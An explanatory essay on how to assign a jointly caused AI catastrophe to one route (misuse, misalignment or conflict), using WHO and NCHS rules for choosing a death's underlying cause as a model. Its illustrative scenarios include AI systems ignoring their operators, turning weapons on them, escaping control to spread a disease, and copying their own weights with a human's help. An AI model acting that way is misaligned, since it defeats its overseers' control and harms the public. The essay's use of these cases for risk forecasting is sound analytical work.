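# Attributing a jointly caused AI catastrophe to a single route

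## Why one AI catastrophe can have several causes

Research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually sorts them by cause. People may use an AI system to do harm, an AI system may pursue aims that nobody gave it, or AI may make a war more likely or more destructive. Each of these kinds of cause is a *route* by which AI could lead to catastrophe. A separate probability for each route is useful to forecasters and governments because the remedies differ. For example, vetting a system's users does little about a system that disobeys all of them, and better engineering alone will not prevent a war between two nuclear powers.

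One disaster can involve several routes. For example, a terrorist group might launch an AI system that then stops obeying it. If a forecaster gives separate probabilities for misuse and misalignment, this disaster could count toward either, both or neither. The forecaster therefore needs an *attribution rule*, a stated procedure for deciding which route or routes a catastrophe counts under. Mortality statisticians face the same choice, since most death certificates list several causes but the tables show only one. An attribution rule also requires defined categories, and the categories for AI are disputed.

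### What the terms mean

*Catastrophe* has no settled threshold. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, use the word for recoverable harm to roughly 10% of the world's population. They reserve "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the most extreme outcomes into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which people might live through in material comfort. Here, a catastrophe is anything at or above the 10% mark, recoverable or not. The attribution problem arises at every level of severity, though the mix of routes may change with the threshold. One group with a dangerous tool can probably harm a tenth of humanity more easily than it can cause human extinction, so two forecasters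 who agree about misuse may still give different figures for it because they use different thresholds.

Most of the groupings that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys include misuse and misalignment, though the names vary. Fewer clearly include conflict. One grouping has a heading for an AI race, and others have only a broad heading for "systemic" or "structural" risks.

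*Misuse* means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause the harm. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, adds the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) That condition suits a company that has to police its customers, but it excludes a developer who builds a system for mass killing. Grey and Segerie's main definition has no such condition, and they count states and corporations among the possible misusers. The wider definition applies here, with one restriction for wartime.

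*Conflict* means war or hostile rivalry between states or groups in which AI helps cause the destruction, even if it does none of the fighting. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after a first attack. If AI helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other can no longer count on being able to strike back, and even a government with purely defensive motives comes under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war that AI does fight. Rival governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones, crossing one line triggers an automatic response that crosses another, and the exchange grows until almost everyone is dead.

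The border between conflict and misuse needs a convention, because a general who orders an AI-directed bombardment is also using AI to cause harm. If every such order counted as misuse, hardly any war with AI weapons would be a case of conflict alone. So a state's military use of AI in a war it is fighting counts as conflict, and misuse covers only cases where a person or group turns a system to mass harm outside the state's orders, as a terrorist cell or a mutinous unit would. The convention is rough, and would wrongly count a genocide as conflict if a government carried it out under cover of war.

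*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It is the hardest of the three to define. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several rival definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, in a broad sense of "knowingly". They classify mistakes separately, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

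Some of these choices determine in advance whether joint cases can exist at all. Grey and Segerie write that misalignment risks, unlike misuse, occur despite good human intentions. Taken strictly, this makes the two mutually exclusive, so a runaway system launched by a terrorist would not count as misaligned even if it ignored the terrorist's orders. A looser definition can include too much. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that unless the relevant intention is fixed independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Few people who start a war intend its full result, so under such a definition nearly every AI-assisted war would have misalignment among its causes. The better test is what developers and users wanted the system to do, as far as anyone could have established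 that before the event. By this test, the drones in the red-line story are aligned because they do what their governments programmed them to do, even though no government wanted the outcome.

A *joint catastrophe* is one to which two or more routes contributed.

### Do the categories fit the likely cases?

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) describes a common scheme that classifies AI catastrophes by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, but it happened through error. She finds the scheme unhelpful once she applies it to a specific scenario, involving a businessman called Bob.

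In Grace's example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His firm will thrive with it and struggle without it. He also suspects that if many people buy such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles while expecting climate change to be a disaster for somebody later. The systems eventually put all the resources of the universe into many successful 21st-century companies. This outcome satisfies the AI systems' values, which suggests misalignment. It happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which suggests misuse. Lawmakers and the technology's makers also left the decision to Bob, which may have been an accident. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future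 rather than an odd corner case.

Whether Bob is a misuser depends on how much foresight misuse requires. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, points to the grades that lawyers use: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident. Bob only suspects what will happen, so he belongs near recklessness. If misuse requires using the system in order to do harm, as it does here, Bob is a careless customer and his story is one of misalignment alone. If recklessness is enough, it is a joint case. The definition of misuse therefore determines whether the case is single-route or joint before any attribution rule is applied.

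Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to the scheme on different grounds. They argue that talk of misuse and accidents tends to focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They propose a *structural perspective*, which covers how a technology changes the circumstances and incentives under which people make decisions, and how those incentives shape the technology in turn. One prominent reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, gives part of the blame to European railways, even though nobody misused them and they ran as designed. On that reading, their interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

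Their second example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A more careful engineer might have helped in that one case. From the structural perspective, though, the risk in many situations would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently, just as the steepness of a slope may matter more to an avalanche than whatever set it off.

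In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that people should stop using the two terms without caveats ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He says "accident" excuses developers who should have known better and in some cases did. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the catastrophe, but he thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Instead, he argues, people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

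Several commenters on his post reasonably defended the distinction. Rohin Shah answered that calling something an "accident" does not excuse anyone, since people use the word for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and still blame Boeing. Rob Bensinger called the concepts "very natural", whatever the faults of the terms, because the developers either intended the bad result or did not. He would count a would-be dictator's failure to align his system as an accident. Steven Byrnes found it "very useful" to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He reported that newcomers keep assuming he means the second when he means the first. A commenter called zeshen drew a comparison with guns, where safety protocols help when an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, laws and better security help against school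 shootings, and better international relations help against war. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, and zeshen agreed with regard to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

Byrnes also accepted that misuse and accident make a bad dichotomy. If two countries at war each used an AGI to win and humanity died in the crossfire, he would call the result neither. He still thought the line between what designers intended and what they never wanted was "pretty solid". Krueger argued that it would be odd to say the designers in that war had intended human extinction, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes regarded such cases as edge cases. Much of the disagreement is about how common unclear and mixed cases are, and neither man offered evidence on that. If they are rare, a forecaster can put them in almost any category with little effect on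 the figures, but if they are common, the figures depend on where they are put.

A better argument for keeping the categories comes from *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025). They argue that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, and that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse because it would also do what bad users want. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse, although some approaches could in principle avoid this. Combining the two categories would hide this trade-off. The argument holds even if most real catastrophes would have both causes, because a safety measure can still affect each cause differently.

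The structural view is harder to turn into a route. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse, and concludes that on this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. That is a reason to use conflict as the route instead. A war either happens or does not, so it can be assigned a probability. Hostile rivalry short of war is more a matter of degree, so including it brings back some of the vagueness.

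### Lists of risks that admit overlap

Most people who classify AI risks know that their categories overlap. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility": humans for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and interactions within complex systems for what they call systemic risks. They also write that most risks arise from a combination of factors, such as misuse that corrupts a system's training and so causes misalignment. Their division serves its purpose, which is to explain the subject and find points for intervention, but it doesn't help someone decide which party's responsibility is primary when two have contributed.

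Shah and colleagues describe their four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and say the list is not a categorisation. They expect many concrete scenarios to mix several areas. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the developer's control. They would address this case mainly with the safeguards for misuse and misalignment. This overlap causes few problems for an engineer choosing safeguards, but a forecaster who gave each area a probability and added the four figures would count the scenario twice.

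A scheme that assigns each catastrophe a single cause still has to put the mixed cases somewhere. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) maintain a database, *The AI Risk Repository*, that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They code the cause of each risk as human, AI or "other", and never as more than one of these. "Other" made up 21% of the coded risks, but this category also includes risks whose source described the cause ambiguously or not at all, so the figure does not measure the share of joint cases. The entries are also descriptions in documents, and they are not weighted by how likely each risk is. The claim that most AI catastrophes would have mixed causes therefore rests on judgement.

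### The running example

The figures in this example are invented round numbers, not estimates. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe within some fixed period at 10%, and that misalignment, misuse and conflict are the only routes. She divides the 10 percentage points among the seven possible combinations of one or more routes.

| Routes that contribute | Percentage points | Order of events in the story |
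|---|---|---|
| Misalignment alone | 2 | |
| Misuse alone | 1 | |
| Conflict alone | 1 | |
| Misalignment with misuse | 2 | (a) misuse, then misalignment |
| Misalignment with conflict | 1 | (b) conflict, then misalignment |
| Misuse with conflict | 1 | (c) misuse, then conflict |
| All three | 2 | (d) conflict, then misuse, then misalignment |
| Total | 10 | |

The seven cells do not overlap, so they add up to 10 without any rule, but we need one to divide that total into three figures, one per route. Four of the points involve a single route and are easy to assign. The other six belong to joint catastrophes, and we need the rule to assign them because each involves more than one route.

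An extortion gang steals an advanced AI system and directs it to break into the power grids of several countries. Once inside, the system stops following the gang's orders and keeps the grids down to pursue its own aims, and the long blackout is catastrophic.

(b) Two states go to war, and the losing side hands control of its weapons to an AI system that its own engineers consider unreliable. The system pursues aims that nobody in the government or army intended, and turns the weapons first on its operators and then on the general population.

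(c) A terrorist group uses an obedient AI system to attack a nuclear power's early-warning network, and hides its own role. The government blames a rival state and retaliates, and a nuclear war follows.

(d) During a war, a faction within one army defies its commanders and uses an AI system to spread a disease among the enemy's civilians. The system then escapes the faction's control and spreads the disease across the world, for aims the faction never gave it.

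Most of story (a) appears in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which describes how a bad actor might give AI agents ambitious goals and little supervision, because agents work better without restrictions, and so create ideal conditions for a system that seeks power for itself. Story (b) resembles the view of Bob Work, an American defence policymaker whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote. Work knew that autonomous weapons can fail, and he expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and left it at a disadvantage against opponents who operate at machine speed.

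Each joint cell has one story with one order of events, because some attribution rules give different answers when the order changes. A real forecast would be messier, since the same cell can include different orders. For example, Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious helper. This belongs in the same cell as story (a), but here the misalignment comes before the misuse.

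## How death certificates yield one underlying cause

Official tables of deaths use an *exclusive rule*, an attribution rule that counts each case under exactly one cause. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the current version in its reference guide to ICD-11, the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases. A certifier, usually a doctor, lists the conditions that led to the death. A coder, often with the help of software, then assigns each condition a code and selects one as the *underlying cause*, which goes in the tables.

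Countries adopt new revisions at different speeds. The United States still uses ICD-10, which it introduced for deaths in 1999, according to *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026* (2026) from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). NCHS is the federal agency that compiles American figures on causes of death. The certificate's layout and the definition of the underlying cause are essentially the same in ICD-10 and ICD-11.

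### The two parts of the certificate

Part 1 of the international certificate has four lines, (a) to (d), joined by the words "due to". The certifier enters the condition that led directly to death, known as the *terminal cause*, on line (a), the cause of that condition on line (b), and so on, using as many lines as needed. One of WHO's examples is an extensive haemorrhage, due to traumatic amputation of the right leg, due to a bus accident. The certifier should also give the time between the onset of each condition and death.

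Part 2 is for other significant conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. For example, a certifier might enter a heart attack in Part 1 and diabetes in Part 2. Here, *contributing cause* means any condition in either part that helped to cause the death but is not the underlying cause. NCHS uses "contributory cause" more narrowly, excluding conditions in the chain.

An AI catastrophe would raise the same question of what belongs in the chain. In story (a) of the running example, a gang steals an AI system, which then pursues its own aims. If the gang's instructions gave the system those aims, the misalignment is part of the chain and goes on the line above the theft. If the system already had those aims and the theft only gave it an opportunity, a certifier would have some reason to put the misalignment in Part 2. The story fits either reading, so someone would have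 to choose one before a coder could start work.

### Why the tables show an early cause

WHO defines the underlying cause as "the disease or injury which initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to ...". For accidents and violence, it is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. The definition uses such an early point to aid prevention, because a public health measure that breaks the chain of events at the start also prevents everything that would have followed. In the bus example, a faster ambulance might have stopped the haemorrhage, but a safer crossing would have saved the leg as well. A table of terminal causes would be of little use to a road planner because it would list this death under haemorrhage.

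But the first link is not always the best place to intervene, and WHO does not always require coders to select it. WHO's stated purpose is to "produce the most useful mortality statistics possible", and it accepts that some of its instructions, which coders must follow anyway, may look wrong from a purely medical point of view. A country that thinks it has found an error should report it to WHO, because correcting it alone would make the country's figures harder to compare with others. The underlying cause therefore depends both on what happened to the patient and on a decision about what health authorities need to know.

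That is a sensible basis for an attribution rule, but a table based on such a rule cannot settle a dispute about which of two causes was really responsible for a death.

### Finding the starting point

The coder begins by looking for the *starting point*, the condition that set off the chain. WHO divides this search into eight steps, SP1 to SP8:

- SP1: If the certificate lists only one condition, the coder selects it.
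- SP2: If the certifier used only one line of Part 1, the coder selects the first condition on that line, even if Part 2 lists others.
- SP3: If the certifier used several lines, the coder selects the first condition on the lowest used line, provided that it could have caused every condition above it.
- SP4: If it could not, the coder looks for chains that end in the terminal cause, and selects the start of the first one mentioned.
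- SP5: If there is no such chain, the coder selects the terminal cause itself.
- SP6: If another condition on the certificate obviously caused the one selected so far, the coder switches to that condition and checks again. The obvious cause may be in Part 2.
- SP7: If the selected condition is ill-defined, such as respiratory failure, and the certificate also lists a better-defined one, the coder ignores the ill-defined condition and starts again.
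- SP8: The coder does the same with conditions unlikely to cause death, such as hearing loss, unless they led to something serious. Tooth decay remains the starting point if it caused an abscess that led to fatal sepsis.

On a correctly completed certificate, the starting point is the first condition on the lowest line filled in. Much of the rest of the procedure deals with certificates that are incomplete, vague or out of order.

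Steps SP3 and SP4 test only whether one condition *can* cause another. WHO tells coders to accept the certifier's account as far as possible, including an improbable link if some unreported step would explain it, but it also lists links they must reject. Coders may not accept cholera, suicide or most cancers as due to anything else, though they may accept certain cancers as due to HIV. If a certificate gave a haemorrhage, due to suicide, due to depression, the coder would trace the haemorrhage back to suicide but not to depression.

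A psychiatrist might well object to that result. WHO explains that it sometimes rejects a medically acceptable link because a later step in the chain matters more for public health. The list also limits how far back the coder may go. Most causes have causes of their own, so without a limit, a rule that selects the first one would give an answer that depends on how much history the certifier chose to write down.

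The steps for selecting an underlying cause become less convincing when there are two parallel causal chains. WHO illustrates this with three certificates for a death from pneumonia that list the same five conditions, each in a different order.

| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line (a) | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Line (b) | Hip fracture, heart failure | Heart failure, hip fracture | Hip fracture, heart failure |
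| Line (c) | Tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis | Coronary atherosclerosis, tripped on carpet | Coronary atherosclerosis, tripped on carpet |
| Starting point | Tripped on carpet | Coronary atherosclerosis | Tripped on carpet |

The coder works down from the pneumonia and reads each line from left to right. In the first version, a trip over the carpet can cause a hip fracture, which can lead to pneumonia, so the coder selects the trip. In the second, the first condition listed that can cause pneumonia is heart failure, which coronary atherosclerosis (narrowing of the heart's arteries) can cause, so the coder selects atherosclerosis. The third version has the same line (c) as the second, but the hip fracture comes first on line (b). Atherosclerosis cannot cause a hip fracture, so the coder selects the trip instead. Later steps could still change these results, but at this point the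 selected cause of the same death has changed between heart disease and an accident because a doctor wrote two conditions in a different order.

*Improving medical certification of cause of death*, a set of strategies for reducing certification mistakes, counts listing several causes on one line as a major error, because it gives the coder more than one possible sequence to choose from and makes the right underlying cause harder to select. Better forms cannot eliminate the problem, because some causes do act at the same time. In another of WHO's examples, a patient dies of sepsis due to peritonitis, an infection of the abdominal lining. Part 2 lists a blocked artery to the gut and a ruptured appendix, and either is an obvious cause of the peritonitis. The coder selects the blocked artery because the certifier mentioned it first.

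This tie-break is useful because every coder will reach the same answer from the same certificate, but it does not show that the artery mattered more than the appendix. A rule for AI catastrophes would need its own tie-break for cases where two routes contribute independently.

### Modifying the starting point

The starting point is provisional. The coder then applies four modification steps, M1 to M4, any of which may replace it.

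Step M1 uses tables of special instructions for particular pairs of conditions. Some apply if the second condition appears anywhere on the certificate, others only if the certifier reported it as a consequence of the first. In step M2 the coder replaces a general term with a more precise one. For example, if Part 1 gives only "stroke" and Part 2 gives a haemorrhage within the brain, the coder selects the haemorrhage. In step M3, if the answer has changed since SP8, the coder repeats SP6, M1 and M2, with some exceptions. Step M4 covers surgery, injuries, poisoning and deaths connected with pregnancy.

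These steps can move the underlying cause from one end of the chain of events to the other. In a WHO example, a certificate lists a heart attack on line (a), due to coronary atherosclerosis on line (b), due to generalised atherosclerosis (narrowed arteries throughout the body) on line (c). The starting point is generalised atherosclerosis, because it began the chain. A special instruction then replaces it with coronary atherosclerosis, and a further one replaces that with the heart attack. The tables therefore give the terminal cause, the last event before death, as the underlying cause.

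WHO does not explain this choice in the example, but it says generally that a modified code often combines the starting point with another condition, or names a consequence of special importance to public health. A large entry for generalised atherosclerosis would probably give a health ministry less information than separate entries for heart attacks and strokes. Death statistics are an imperfect precedent for counting every case under its first cause. The definition selects the first cause, but the detailed instructions override it where WHO thinks a later one is more informative.

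Under some modifications, the coder uses a single code that names two conditions instead of choosing between them. When tuberculosis causes meningitis, the coder selects tuberculous meningitis. ICD-11 also has a group of codes for HIV disease associated with tuberculosis. Each death still counts once, so the totals add up, and the table shows that two conditions were involved.

In medicine, combined codes are practical for only a small fraction of the possible pairs, because ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories, which make roughly 32 million pairs. Three AI routes make only three pairs and one group of three, so a forecaster could publish a figure for each of these combinations, as in the running example.

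### Intent, and deaths from several drugs

For deaths from injury or poisoning, coders also consider whether anyone meant to cause harm. They use the *manner of death*, which the certificate records separately from the chain in Part 1. If the provisional underlying cause is an injury, the coder follows step M4, replacing the injury with the event that caused it and recording the main injury as well. The underlying cause of death from a bullet wound is therefore the shooting, and its code depends on the intent behind it.

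The American list of causes in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) has separate entries for firearm deaths by accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined intent, so a reader who wants a total for firearms has to add them up. The list also separates "operations of war" from homicide, which is a precedent for the convention adopted earlier that a state's military use of AI in war counts as conflict and not misuse.

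Separating intent from means is useful for AI because misuse depends on what a person wanted, while misalignment depends on what the system was pursuing. An investigator could record the two separately, as a coder records both a homicide and the weapon, without treating evidence for one as evidence against the other. The investigator would still need a rule for choosing one route.

For a death from drug poisoning, the coder can add a code for the specific substance. If the certificate names more than one, WHO's instructions direct the coder to identify the one most likely to have caused the death. This choice depends on relative importance rather than the order of events, which often does not matter for drugs taken together because none of them causes the others. The test works well when one drug was present at a lethal dose and the rest were incidental, but badly when two drugs were each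 survivable and only the combination killed, because the coder then attributes the death to one drug that would not have caused it alone.

### How often certifiers make mistakes

The coding steps can only work on what the certifier wrote, and certifiers make many mistakes. *Common errors in reporting cause-of-death statement on death certificates* (2021) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covered 35 articles and produced these estimates of how common each error is:

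| Error | Pooled frequency |
|---|---|
| No time interval for the conditions | 80.9% |
| Missing or inappropriate accompanying conditions | 45.1% |
| Incorrect underlying cause | 38.9% |
| Improper sequence | 36.2% |
| Only the mechanism of death given | 23.9% |
| Competing causes | 21.5% |
| Two or more conditions on one line | 19.3% |

Some of these errors do more harm than others. A coder can often repair an improper sequence, since steps SP4 to SP6 exist partly for that purpose. An incorrect but plausible underlying cause is more likely to reach the tables, because coders have to respect the certifier's opinion. A missing time interval removes one of the few checks on the order of events. WHO does not allow coders to accept one condition as the cause of another that had lasted longer, but when a duration is missing, they must assume there is no conflict.

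Estimates also vary with the setting and what the researchers counted as an error. *The quality of death certification practice in Greece* summarises earlier work in which 39% to 61% of stated causes were inaccurate in studies of whole populations. In hospital studies, major errors affected 32% to 45% of certificates, and some studies found at least a small error in up to 99%. The 99% figure mostly reflects how easy it is to make a minor error on the form. The other figures are more worrying because they concern mistakes that can change the tabulated cause. The rate of misreporting also differs between causes of death, which distorts comparisons between them more than a uniform rate would.

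*Common errors in reporting cause-of-death statement on death certificates* lists poor training among the main explanations for these errors, along with doctors' limited understanding of why certificates matter and a lack of quality checks. In the pooled estimates in *Effectiveness of training interventions to improve quality of medical certification*, training reduced improper sequences by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 24) and certificates with several causes on one line by 14 points (10 to 17). The estimated fall in ill-defined underlying causes was 10 points, but the interval ran from a 3-point rise to a 22-point fall, so that improvement may not be real. The results for improper sequences varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to what any one course would achieve.

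Certifiers make these mistakes even though they have a standard form and often the patient's medical history. An investigator reconstructing the order of events after an AI catastrophe would probably have less information, and a forecaster has to imagine the order in advance. A rule that depends heavily on the exact order will be hard for either of them to apply reliably.

### The same deaths under two sets of rules

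Certifier error is one source of uncertainty in the tables. The coding rules are another, and their effect is easier to measure, because an agency can code the same certificates twice. Anderson and colleagues did this for NCHS when the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10. They took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, and compared the underlying cause under each revision. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

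comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means the change of revision had no net effect on the number of deaths assigned to the cause. A ratio of 0.7 means the new revision assigns 70 deaths to the cause for every 100 under the old one. Both counts use the same certificates, so medical changes between years cannot explain any difference.

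| Cause | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.6957 | Coders treat it as a consequence of many more conditions |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Coders ignore cardiac arrest if a better-defined cause is listed |
| All cancers | 1.0068 | Gains from pneumonia and losses to other causes nearly cancel out |
| Accidents | 1.0303 | Gains from pneumonia and cardiac arrest |
| Stroke and related diseases | 1.0588 | Gains from pneumonia |
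| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Gains from pneumonia, and septic shock moves into the category |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | The category accepts less definite diagnoses |

The fall in deaths attributed to pneumonia came from a change to one rule. Rule 3 of ICD-10, the counterpart of step SP6 in ICD-11, applies when the selected condition is obviously a direct consequence of another one on the certificate. ICD-9 had a similar rule, but ICD-10 extended it to many more conditions that can lead to pneumonia. Coders therefore attributed many of these deaths to heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes instead.

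Almost all of the decline in recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia between 1998 and 1999 was an effect of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Deaths fell from 91,871 in 1998, under ICD-9, to 63,686 in 1999, under ICD-10, a drop of 30.7% that could be mistaken for a medical success. Anderson and colleagues multiplied the 1998 figure by the combined ratio for the two diseases, 0.6982, and got 64,144, which reduced the drop to 0.7%.

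Pneumonia was vulnerable to the change of rule because it often appears on certificates with other conditions, while the ratios for suicide and homicide were very close to 1. A change of rule can only move cases with more than one candidate cause. In the running example, misuse is the only cause in just one of the six percentage points that involve it, so a new rule could greatly change the figure for misuse even if the forecaster's beliefs stayed the same. If two forecasters publish different probabilities for misuse, the first thing to check is whether they used the same rule.

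The agency could run this comparison because the certificates preserve every condition the certifier reported. If a forecaster publishes the probability of each combination of routes, with the order of events, readers can likewise apply a different rule and see what changes, which they can't do with three route probabilities alone.

The study's sample was not random, because the coding software rejected about a fifth of all records and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time. The rejected records more often involved rare causes, some external causes, and complications of surgery or drugs. Anderson and colleagues called the results preliminary and withheld ratios they considered unreliable, but they thought serious bias was unlikely for most causes. These limits cast little doubt on a change as large as the one for pneumonia.

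Some large changes had causes other than the selection rules. Alzheimer's deaths rose by more than 10,000, and about 95% of the increase came from deaths that ICD-9 had classified as presenile dementia. ICD-10 counted a certificate that said "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as Alzheimer's disease, which ICD-9 had not done. This moved the boundary of a category, as the choice of whether recklessness is enough for misuse would. As a result, Alzheimer's disease entered the ten leading causes of death at number eight, and chronic liver disease dropped off the list.

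Assumptions about missing information also affected the counts. Under ICD-9, coders assumed that a vehicle accident on a road involved a motor vehicle, even if the certificate did not say so. ICD-10 removed the assumption, and the number of deaths attributed to motor vehicle accidents fell by about 15%. American officials then restored it for accidents on roads, which raised the ratio of ICD-10 to ICD-9 deaths from 0.8527 to 0.9754. An investigator with no evidence about an AI system's aims would need a similar default, and the choice of default could noticeably change the share of catastrophes attributed to misalignment.

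When a death certificate lists two separate cancers in different organ systems, ICD-10 coders assign the death to a code for independent cancers at multiple sites. Under ICD-9, coders selected one of the two. If stomach cancer was on line (a) and breast cancer on line (b), they selected breast cancer because it was on the lowest line. The residual group that includes the ICD-10 code, "all other and unspecified malignant neoplasms", grew by about 12.5%, mainly because of this change. The new code avoids an arbitrary choice, but the underlying-cause tables do not show which two cancers the patient had.

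## Choosing the cause that started the chain

A forecaster who follows the mortality statisticians counts each AI catastrophe under the route that started the chain of events leading to it. The argument from prevention applies here too. If diplomats had averted the war in story (d), the army faction would have had no enemy civilians to attack, and the AI system would have had no outbreak to spread. The rule also assigns each catastrophe to only one route, so the figures for the three routes add up to the total. However, someone has to write down the chain of events before applying the rule.

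### A disaster certificate

The international death certificate is easy to adapt. The table below shows how an investigator might fill one in for story (d), in which a faction uses an AI system to spread a disease and then loses control of the system. The times are invented and count back from the day the death toll passes a tenth of humanity.

| Part and line | Entry | Route | Time before that day |
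|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a) | Worldwide epidemic | None | 3 months |
| 1 (b) | AI system escapes the faction and spreads the disease for its own aims | Misalignment | 4 months |
| 1 (c) | Army faction uses the system to spread the disease among enemy civilians | Misuse | 5 months |
| 1 (d) | War between two states | Conflict | 14 months |
| 2 | Commanders had poor control over who could use the system | None | |
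| 2 | The developer shortened its safety tests to keep up with competitors | None | |
| 2 | Governments were slow to restrict travel | None | |

As on a death certificate, each entry in Part 1 is due to the one below it, and Part 2 lists other contributing conditions. The war is on the lowest line of Part 1 and could have led to everything above it, so a coder would select the war and count the disaster under conflict.

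The same rule applies to the rest of the running example. Misuse comes first in stories (a) and (c), which are together worth 3 points, and the 1 point for misuse alone raises its total to 4. Conflict comes first in stories (b) and (d), also together worth 3 points, and its total is also 4. Misalignment never comes first in a joint case, so it keeps only the 2 points for misalignment alone.

That figure is low for a route that contributes to 7 of the 10 points, because in every joint story that involves misalignment, a person or a government gives the system its opportunity. Real cases would often follow this pattern, since somebody has to switch a system on and give it access to something before it can do much harm. The rule will therefore tend to select misuse or conflict as the cause over misalignment, as long as investigators date misalignment from when the system acts.

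### A defect older than the disaster

Line (b) of the certificate dates the misalignment to four months before the catastrophe, when the system escaped. But if the system formed its unintended aims in training, it already had them when the faction got hold of it, and perhaps before the war began. In story (b), too, the engineers distrusted the system before their side gave it any weapons. If training in story (d) ended two years before the catastrophe, the investigator has to decide whether to write "4 months" or "2 years" on line (b).

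Under WHO's procedure, the two answers lead to different underlying causes, because a newer condition cannot explain an older one. Misalignment that is two years old cannot be due to misuse that began five months ago or a war that began fourteen months ago, so the war no longer explains everything above it. The coder then works down from the epidemic to the misalignment, finds nothing below that could have caused it, and selects the misalignment. If the investigator leaves the interval blank, as doctors usually do, nothing rules out the war, and the coder selects the war instead.

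If investigators always date misalignment from training, it comes first in stories (a), (b) and (d). The running example then gives misalignment 7, misuse 2 and conflict 1. Because training always comes before use, investigators attribute every joint case involving misalignment to misalignment, as they would under a fixed order of priority that puts misalignment first.

An investigator can also backdate conflict. The definition used here includes hostile rivalry, and two states may have been hostile for decades before anybody trained the system. If the rivalries in stories (b), (c) and (d) are that old, an investigator who treats the oldest contributing condition as the start of the chain will attribute all three to conflict.

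| How investigators date the routes | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route from its first act | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Misalignment from training, the others from their first act | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Misalignment from training, conflict from the start of the rivalry, misuse from its first act | 4 | 1 | 5 |

In every row the forecaster expects the same events with the same probabilities.

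WHO's rules for coding deaths vary in how they treat a defect that existed before the fatal event. Coders normally may not accept an accident as due to a disease. If a doctor attributes a car crash to the driver's epilepsy on the death certificate, the crash remains the starting point. But coders may accept a fall as due to osteoporosis, even if the patient's bones had been weak for years. Death statistics therefore offer a precedent for starting the chain at either an AI system's misalignment or the later event.

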